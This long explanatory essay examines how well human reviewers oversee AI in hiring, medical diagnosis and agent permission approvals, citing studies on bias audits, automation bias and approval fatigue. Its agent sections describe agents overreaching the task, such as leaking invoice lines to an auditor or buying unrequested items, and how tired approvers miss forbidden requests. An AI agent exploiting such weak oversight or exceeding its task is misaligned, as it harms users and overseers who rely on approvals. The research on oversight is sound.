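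The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI is stronger, because it comes from the same vacancies. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the top of the list and 0.79 for the candidates they took from it. How they did this is unclear, since the search results hide names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been looking for diversity, perhaps unconsciously. They also found that the ratio rose as recruiters looked more closely, from the candidates who appeared on the screen to those they contacted.

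A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination here, because the main comparison includes every available CV. If many of the vacancies are for electricians, a fair recruiter will contact more men. The figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging one method by itself.

The Danish recruiters also had more options than the participants in the two experiments. They could reject everyone on the AI's list and find other people, whereas the Americans had to choose from the five CVs they were given. An employer that wants its reviewers to correct an AI's bias should probably let them look at candidates the AI did not recommend.

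### Why a reviewer cannot see the pattern

Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply to a company, and the two groups are equally well qualified. An AI recommends 25 of the men and 15 of the women for interview, and a recruiter reviews all 100 recommendations one at a time. If the AI had treated the sexes alike, it would have recommended about 20 of each, so about five women have lost an interview because of their sex.

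The recruiter sees 35 rejected women, 30 of whom would have been rejected anyway. The other five don't stand out, because nearly every file contains something that could justify a rejection, such as a gap between jobs or a lack of experience in the industry. The recruiter could have a sensible reason for agreeing with each rejection and still approve a discriminatory set of decisions.

Anyone who adds up the results can see the gap. The AI recommended 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, so the women's rate was 60 per cent of the men's. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", which treats it as a warning sign when one group's rate is below 80 per cent of the other's. With only 100 applicants, the gap could still be due to chance. If the AI had picked 40 people without regard to sex, a gap at least this large would have appeared about 7 per cent of the time. If the same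 rates held over ten rounds of hiring, with 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women recommended, chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

Real language models often have much smaller biases. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a name typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted the applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. It gave both applicants the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. In the rest, it favoured the white-sounding name 953 times and the Black-sounding name 443 times. Even a recruiter who could see both versions of an application would usually have found no difference, and almost a third of the differences she did find would have favoured the Black-sounding name.

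In the example with 100 applicants, a gap of 2 percentage points amounts to one person. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it from ordinary hiring results, the company would need about 9,400 women and 9,400 men. Testing the AI with paired applications takes far fewer applications, because the two in each pair differ only in the name. With a model like GPT-3.5, about 1,000 pairs would be enough.

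Reviewers may also expect a different bias from the one the model has. The University of Washington describes earlier tests in which three language models that ranked CVs favoured white-sounding names 85 per cent of the time. But Gao and colleagues found that none of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5 significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women. A recruiter who tries to correct for the bias she has read about could therefore make a newer model's bias worse.

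An audit can miss discrimination too if it pools results from different positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications for about 1,700 positions at 150 employers, all screened by one company's AI. Curry's *Stanford Study* (2026) identifies the tool as Pymetrics, which uses online games in the application process. When the researchers pooled all the recommendations, the tool passed the four-fifths rule. When they looked at each position separately, they found that 26 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool failed the rule for their group.

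The same thing could happen to the 100 applicants. If 25 women and 25 men applied for each of two jobs, the AI might recommend 15 women and 10 men for the first and 10 women and 15 men for the second. The totals would be equal, but each job would fail the rule. An audit should look at each job as well as the overall figures. A failure shows the employer where to run a paired test, but it does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in their qualifications.

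Audits also need information that reviewers are better off not seeing. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers then had to infer gender from first names to measure whether women were treated equally. A company could avoid this problem by collecting users' gender but hiding it from recruiters.

Even a good audit cannot identify which five of the 35 rejected women should have had interviews. The company could ask someone to reassess all 35, and the rejected men, from their original applications without seeing the AI's recommendations. This is a better use of a human reviewer than asking her to spot discrimination in a single file.

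### How people judge decisions by humans and AI

Discrimination causes people to lose jobs and loans, and it also insults their dignity by treating them as examples of a group. A human reviewer might still make applicants feel respected, even if she did nothing to reduce bias.

Research on whether people see AI decisions as fairer than human ones is limited, and the results are mixed. Kaya and Bogers review a study by Choung and colleagues in which people recruited online judged AI decisions about job applications to be fairer than human ones. Qin and colleagues found that employees thought AI evaluated their performance more fairly and accurately than the average manager. But Cai and colleagues found that applicants tended to see AI screening of CVs as less fair than human screening. Someone who has had a prejudiced manager may welcome an AI, and an applicant with an unusual career may want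 a person to read her CV.

*The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions* reports a more direct test of human involvement in decisions supported by generative AI. Participants read short scenarios in which the human decision maker was more or less involved. The degree of involvement affected participants' sense of agency, or control over what happens. How dehumanising they found the decision depended on the field, with differences mostly in the health scenarios. These results are weak evidence of how rejected applicants would feel, because people may react differently to an imagined decision than to being refused a real job or loan.

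People's impressions are also a poor guide to whether a decision was fair. The professionals in the European experiment judged the discriminatory AI to be as fair as the other one, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. Applicants usually know much less. A rejected woman who learns that a recruiter read her application may feel better about the result, but she cannot tell whether a man with the same CV would have got an interview. An employer that tells applicants a person reviewed their applications should also tell them whether anyone has compared the results for women and men.

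## Doctors who take advice from a language model

The Danish recruiters improved on their AI's list, but a reviewer can also replace a good recommendation with a worse one. This risk grows as the AI improves, because more of the recommendations a reviewer might change are already right. Medicine has some of the best evidence on this, since researchers have tested doctors, language models and the two together on the same cases. If the model does best alone, a hospital that lets doctors overrule it to keep a human in the loop may be harming patients.

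### Doctors with GPT-4, doctors without it, and GPT-4 alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

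The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases when the researchers gave it a carefully written prompt.

That figure comes from only three runs through six cases, and GPT-4's lead over doctors working without it has a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. The marking may also have helped GPT-4. Doctors earned no points for evidence they left out and had about ten minutes per case, whereas a model can fill in every box in seconds. Still, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored strikingly lower than GPT-4 did alone.

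Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors might do better with training in how to write prompts. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested one version of this idea with chat logs from two trials. Some doctors pasted in the whole case and others typed short, search-engine-style queries, but neither approach led to higher scores.

Doctors did benefit from GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial from the same period. The 92 doctors said what they would do for a patient, a question that often has no single right answer. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such studies.

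### What newer studies have found

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, later updated) tested 101 doctors with GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4. The cases came from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool the doctor liked. The score penalised doctors for including harmful steps or omitting necessary ones, and penalised more serious errors more heavily.

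Doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. The transcripts show that this was partly because doctors often left out of their plans appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, evidently because they knew things that it had missed.

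Accepting everything the AI suggested would have worked here, although people usually warn doctors against it, because more than 80 per cent of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, and a doctor and an AI can both add items to a plan. A bank clerk cannot combine her answer with the AI's in this way when one answer is to approve a loan and the other is to refuse it.

The pattern extends beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and combine their results. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized gain. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working separately. This comparison puts the combination at a slight disadvantage,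 because the better performer in any one experiment may have been partly lucky. The result closely matches that of an earlier review by the same researchers, which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues studied doctors and language models. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises it as finding possible benefits that depended on the task, with substantial uncertainty. It is therefore too early to give one figure for how much a language model helps a doctor.

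Doctors and models sometimes do best together. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, doctors wrote explanations for imagined end-of-life situations in intensive care. Chatbot drafts that a doctor revised received higher ratings for medical validity and empathy than explanations by either alone. Revising a draft is also closer to what a human in the loop does than the task in the other trials, where doctors had a chatbot to consult but could largely ignore it.

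### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors catch a language model's errors. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained errors that the researchers had inserted.

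Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, and the others scored 85 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the cases in which they appeared, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice.

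The comparison group received correct advice, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. The trial therefore cannot show that wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* that experience made a large difference in a simulation of breast imaging. They asked 20 trainee radiologists to assess 15 fictional patients from written descriptions of scans. Each case had two versions, one with the right AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a badly wrong estimate.

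Trainees in their first three years chose the correct next step 77 per cent of the time when the AI's estimate was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For trainees in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, the figures were 91 and 89 per cent. The junior trainees' accuracy fell furthest when a patient had cancer and the AI underestimated the risk. They chose correctly in 12 of 25 of these assessments, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was right.

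Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also found, in an experiment, that experience protects doctors. Laypeople became much less accurate when a language model gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, but practising doctors' accuracy held steady. But expertise may not always be enough. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them.

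Less experienced doctors also have the most to gain from good advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, a language model raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60 to 85 per cent among non-specialists, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. A hospital would therefore benefit most from giving the model to the doctors least able to notice its mistakes.

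### How good a reviewer has to be

A little algebra shows when a reviewer improves on a machine. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The final decision is right if the machine was right and she left its answer alone, or if it was wrong and she corrected it. So the final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

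A doctor improves on the model's accuracy only if the errors she corrects, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the right answers she spoils, *af*. Here *a* is the share of answers the model gets right, *c* is the share of its errors she corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers she spoils. If she corrects 30 per cent of errors and spoils 5 per cent of right answers, she would raise a model's accuracy from 70 to 75.5 per cent, but lower a better model's from 90 to 88.5 per cent.

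Rearranging the condition shows that she helps only if *a* is below a break-even point of *c*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 86 per cent for this reviewer. The breast-imaging results allow a similar estimate for real people, because they show how often trainees were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| | Junior trainees | Senior trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected (*c*) | 45% | 89% |
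| Right answers spoiled (*f*) | 23% | 9% |
| Review helps if the AI's accuracy is below | 67% | 91% |

The senior trainees look like excellent reviewers because they were right about 90 per cent of the time whatever the AI advised. But a reviewer who ignores the AI will correct its errors as often as she is right herself, and spoil its right answers as often as she is wrong, so her break-even point is her own accuracy. To improve on an AI that is more accurate than she is, she has to be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as well as resist automation bias.

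These figures probably overstate the trainees' performance. The wrong estimates of cancer risk were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the researchers chose which cases received them. A real model is more likely to fail on difficult cases, where doctors struggle too.

Under the formula, a doctor who approves every answer without checking it has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so she leaves the machine's accuracy unchanged. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, patients would get more correct decisions from her than from the conscientious reviewer in the example. Her approval would still waste a doctor's time, and the hospital would be misleading patients if it told them that she had checked their results.

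### Grave errors and real patients

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The reviewer who lowered accuracy from 90 to 88.5 per cent corrected 30 errors in every 1,000 cases and introduced 45. She would still reduce the total harm if the errors she corrected were, on average, more than one and a half times as serious as those she introduced. A doctor who overrules the model only when its advice seems dangerous might easily achieve this.

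It is less certain that reviewers catch the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), people predicted students' maths results with the help of recommendations they could adjust. Their adjustments lowered accuracy, and they were less likely to change recommendations with large errors than those with small ones. The participants were mostly students, and the algorithm was not generative AI. Doctors may recognise a dangerous dose more easily than laypeople recognise a bad forecast, but the junior trainees were misled about cancer, and few errors in breast imaging are more serious.

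Some evidence also comes from real patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe work by Agweyu and colleagues in 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians used a language model. In a review of 1,469 visits, the model made actively harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. If the clinicians deliberately rejected the other 48, they corrected about 42 per cent of the harmful advice. The model also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed after two weeks, and the investigators attributed no serious harm to the model.

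A more basic objection to comparing doctors with models is that the test cases are tidier than real patients. In Goh's trial, clinicians had already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. GPT-4's 92 per cent therefore partly reflects the work of the people who prepared its cases. Goh and colleagues warn against reading it as support for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still gathering information while she forms her view.

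Irrelevant details can also make models perform worse. Wu and colleagues changed their cases in ways that did not affect the right treatment, such as adding an item of medical history, and every model did worse on the changed versions. But the models' advice is worth comparing with doing nothing as well as with the doctors' own performance, since some patients wait a long time to see a specialist. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of the cases, compared with between 3 and 25 per cent for the AI systems in the main analysis.

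The objection about tidy cases is a reason to keep a doctor involved, but not to give her the last word on every question. She could examine the patient and check the facts, while the model proposes diagnoses from them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the studies they reviewed differed in other ways that might explain this.

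Accuracy is also only one reason for wanting a human involved. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that knowing what is true does not settle what should be done for a particular patient. A doctor can discuss whether an operation is worth the pain without overruling a diagnosis that the model is more likely to get right.

The case against requiring doctors to review a language model's answers is strongest for narrow questions with a right answer, when a hospital has tested the model on its own patients and found that its doctors introduce more errors than they correct. If the hospital still requires a doctor's approval, it should be able to explain to patients what they gain in return for the extra errors. Few hospitals are likely to have these measurements yet, and a model's score on written cases can't replace them.

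### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to have doctors commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot steer their first impression. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this order with giving doctors the AI from the start, in a trial with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 that set out where it agreed and disagreed with them. Doctors who judged first scored 75 per cent before they saw the AI's opinion and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85 per cent, and the AI alone scored close to 90.

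The difference between 82 and 85 could be due to chance, but the doctors who started with the AI scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a significant difference. So judging first had no clear advantage here. This is not surprising, because the AI was usually right and a doctor who had already settled on a wrong answer had to give it up to benefit from the AI's advice.

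Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice should help more when that advice is wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), which had 150 laypeople assess whether defendants were guilty. In a case where the supposed AI contradicted the evidence, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing its advice were correct, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the advice first.

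But most of this benefit disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's advice. Only 43 per cent of them gave the correct final answer, not significantly more than the 34 per cent in the group that saw the AI's view first. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on a non-committal "medium" probability of guilt. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some doctors who had made a correct diagnosis by themselves also dropped it after reading a wrong suggestion.

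It would therefore be a mistake to ask for a first judgement and then let the doctor quietly replace it. The hospital could keep both and send the case to a second doctor whenever the two answers differ. This would take longer than letting one person decide, but it would use the first doctor's independent judgement.

The model's answer also has to be independent of the doctor's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but the doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and these appeared from the transcripts to influence its analysis. A doctor who gets her own opinion back from the AI may mistake it for confirmation. The hospital can prevent this by giving the model the case without her answer.

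### Sending only doubtful cases to a doctor

A reviewer who introduces more errors than she corrects may still be useful where the model is least reliable. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases, gets 900 right and marks 200 as doubtful. It is right in 120 of the doubtful cases and in 780 of the other 800. The reviewer from the earlier example again corrects 30 per cent of the model's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its right answers.

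| Cases the doctor reviews | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| All 1,000 | 30 | 45 | 885 |
| The 200 doubtful ones | 24 | 6 | 918 |

She also has five times as long for each case and more reason to expect a mistake, so she might correct more than 30 per cent. But the doubtful cases may be hard for her too.

The scheme depends on the model being less confident in the answers it gets wrong. If it picked 200 cases at random, her review would lower the total slightly, to 897. Wu and colleagues say models cannot reliably signal uncertainty, so a model's own confidence is a risky basis for choosing which cases go to a doctor.

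Asking other models to rate the advice is a promising alternative. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases and saw a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. The trial shows that warnings can help a reviewer, but the doctors still handled every case, so it did not test whether a reviewer can safely skip cases without warnings.

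In the example, the model gives confident but wrong answers for 20 patients, and no doctor reviews their cases. A doctor who reviewed every case would have corrected six of these errors, so six people are worse off under the selective scheme. But she would also have changed 39 of the model's confident right answers to wrong ones. Since nobody knows beforehand which patients will be affected, each has a better chance of a correct decision if the doctor reviews only the doubtful cases. The hospital should still have doctors assess a random sample of the other cases without seeing the model's answers, because otherwise it would not find out if the number of confident mistakes rose from 20 to 100.

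## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as opening emails, changing records and sending files, and it may ask a person for permission before taking some of them. Unlike a doctor who reviews a model's finished diagnosis, this person sees only the next step in each request. They may answer hundreds of requests a day, and nearly all of them are harmless.

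When an agent can't act until a reviewer clicks to approve, there is a human in the loop in the strictest sense. But there is growing evidence that approving actions this way makes people worse reviewers. If so, it may be unfair for an organisation to blame a reviewer for carelessness that the job caused.

### A day of invoices

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that handles suppliers' invoices in the company's accounting software. The agent monitors a mailbox, reads the invoices attached to emails, matches each one to a known supplier and drafts an entry for the accounts, but it does not pay anyone. A human supervisor may have to act at four of the 11 steps Microsoft lists: looking at the incoming email, helping to identify the supplier, checking the record of a new supplier, and confirming or correcting the draft.

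The agent can process up to 500 invoices a day. A supervisor who looked at each invoice once would have 58 seconds for it in an eight-hour day without a break. Checking both the email and the draft would leave 29 seconds for each. Microsoft intends to make some of the steps optional, so the number of requests will depend on how a company sets up the agent.

According to Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities*, a red circle shows the supervisor of an AI agent how many tasks are waiting. When the supervisor opens a draft, each field that the agent filled in has an icon beside it, white for standard confidence and orange for low. Each icon comes with a short reason, such as "based on vendor history". When the supervisor presses "Confirm", the agent continues. If they press "Done" on a document, the software records their name and the date.

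The agent does not compare invoices with purchase orders or look for anomalies. An invoice for forty chairs that nobody ordered could therefore produce a draft with the right supplier, the right amount and a white icon beside every field. The supervisor would discover the problem only if he checked for a purchase order himself.

Approvers cannot see other problems because the requests arrive one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent copies individual invoice lines into a file called report.csv and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of the invoice lines the agent put in the file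 several steps earlier.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which were forbidden. They divided the volunteers into four groups, which saw different prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55 | 92 | 16 |
| Exact details of the action | 43 | 90 | 23 |
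| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 33 | 88 | 39 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24 | 86 | 33 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the shortest one, and people still approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. They may do worse at work, where forbidden requests are rare.

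Poor approval prompts also cause problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of them the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the study covers only reported problems, it cannot show how often review works.

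### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say reviewers get tired from repeated approvals, have too much to read, lose track of what the system is doing, and gradually lose their skills. The evidence for these claims varies in quality.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker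 to approve them from the start. Even so, fatigue is a plausible explanation for much of the fall.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

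There is also evidence, most of it self-reported, that agents give people too much to read. Agents can produce long records of their reasoning and actions, and 42 per cent of respondents to the same questions said they sometimes skipped or cut short reading the reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information. In Hossain's experiment, people found the full log much more demanding than the short prompt.

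Psychologists call a person's grasp of what a system is doing and why "situation awareness". Research, mainly on older automation, shows that people lose it when they move from doing a task to monitoring it. The evidence on agents comes from interviews. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, and one of Salerno's interviewees could not tell what instructions the agent's helper agents were following. An invoice supervisor who spends a minute on each bill might similarly fail to notice that one supplier has billed for the same repair in March, April and May.

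The evidence that reviewers of agents lose their skills is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into older automation and chatbots, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. That study doesn't show that a reviewer would lose the ability to judge an invoice. A more relevant study, by Balepur and colleagues, found that students with coding agents initially completed more of their tasks but understood the code less well. This suggests that beginners may fail to acquire a skill, but it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. Loss of expertise could take years to appear, and only a fifth of Salerno's respondents had used agents for more than two years.

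Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired reviewer who accepts any confident summary rewards the agent for sounding confident. Later reviewers get plans that are easier to skim and harder to question. The researchers present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed the whole loop.

### Carelessness or well-founded trust?

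Anthropic says that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure from the company of 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were fine.

Users also hand over more as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rises above 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over the same range, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupt rises from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable, but users who no longer receive approval requests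 can intervene only by interrupting, so some increase was likely even if they were paying less attention.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 28 to 42 per cent, while comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. Approvals of code written by humans fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The rise in approvals of agents' code also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which makes it less likely that the cause was an improvement in the agents for everyone.

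Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had learned to trust the agent would still inspect its code just as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so good code gets fewer comments as well as more approvals. Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, so they cannot tell the two explanations apart.

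Anthropic's experiment comes closer to separating the two readings, since well-founded trust in routine requests does not justify approving a plainly dangerous command. Both readings are probably partly right. People learn, correctly, that almost every request is safe, then stop reading and miss the exception. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which suggests that they have not stopped judging altogether, although some of those rejections must come from people who changed their minds about what they wanted.

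How quickly attention fades affects who is to blame. An employer that knows this and still sends one person 500 requests a day puts that person in the moral crumple zone. A reviewer who has time to read the requests but switches them off for convenience has less of an excuse. Many cases fall in between. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, for example, said they would read nothing if they had three hours to deliver something.

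### What reviewers say about the work

One of Salerno's interviewees called reading and approving requests "exhausting". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Agents also move work from the people who write to the people who check. A programmer with an agent might submit ten changes in the time one used to take, but a colleague still has to review all ten. In Yu's data, the median time before a reviewer responded rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Growing backlogs are a likely reason, though the agents may also have started submitting work at less convenient times. The person who delegates benefits from the speed, but if someone else does the checking, a measure of the first person's output won't include the reviewer's extra work.

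*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure borderline answers received fair marks. The workshops were small, but the finding suggests that people find checking less unpleasant when their judgement can make a difference.

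In a Business Today column, a KPMG partner worries about where future reviewers will come from. Credit analysts and claims specialists learned judgement by doing junior work and having their mistakes corrected, and companies often automate that work first. The partner adds that a team that used to review 50 decisions a day may soon face 500, and that ambitious people avoid reviewing because it does little for their careers. The column gives opinions and no data, but Bainbridge noted the same concern about automated plants in 1983.

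Accounts departments could face the same problem if agents take over the typing that taught junior clerks which suppliers overcharge. Each employer can save money by cutting junior posts and hiring experienced reviewers trained elsewhere. If every employer does this, there will eventually be too few experienced reviewers to hire.

### Remedies for tired reviewers

The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides only the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

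Asking people for approval less often does not guarantee that they will pay more attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who were asked about every action blocked 60 per cent of these overreaching actions. Those who first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action received 11 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40 per cent.

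The rules had little effect because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They then approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40 per cent among people who had no rules. They may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the danger. Some may also have wanted the lounge pass; Yan counted any action outside the task as overreach, even if the participant welcomed it. Eighteen requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment is of little use for predicting how someone who receives 500 would respond. It does suggest that a company should settle the routine cases itself and not rely on each user to do so.

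Making actions easy to reverse is a more dependable remedy, because it limits the damage from a careless approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether the user can undo the action. When an agent handles invoices, the company can easily correct a draft, but it may struggle to recover a payment and cannot take back a file emailed to an auditor. The payment and the email therefore deserve a person's attention more than the draft does. Ramp, which sells invoice agents, promises that no money moves until a human confirms it. Payment is the right point to require approval, but Ramp also advertises that its agents recommend whether to approve each bill so that decision makers can "skim".

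Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation between tasks, and Yu and colleagues want to limit how many agents' changes any one reviewer handles. Rotation may help with fatigue, but rested reviewers are still a poor safeguard if the prompt they see is bad. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session. Frequent rotation could also remove people just as they learn how a particular agent tends to fail.

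Regular practice without the tool addresses the loss of skill and could also teach juniors. It takes working time, and its benefit for reviewers of agents is unproven, but a company can also use it to learn how often the agent is wrong. For example, a clerk could enter 20 invoices a day from the originals, without seeing the agent's drafts, and the company could compare the clerk's entries with the agent's.

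Planted errors would show how often a supervisor misses mistakes. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. A supervisor who handles 500 a day would see one about every two days. If the company plants five more each day, he would see one about every hour and a half, which gives him more reason to look. The software must remove the planted errors before the agent acts, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that testers saw. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may start working to score well on the measure. A company should tell supervisors about the practice and respond to a missed error with a break or a lighter load, without cutting their pay.

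### From approving each step to supervising the whole

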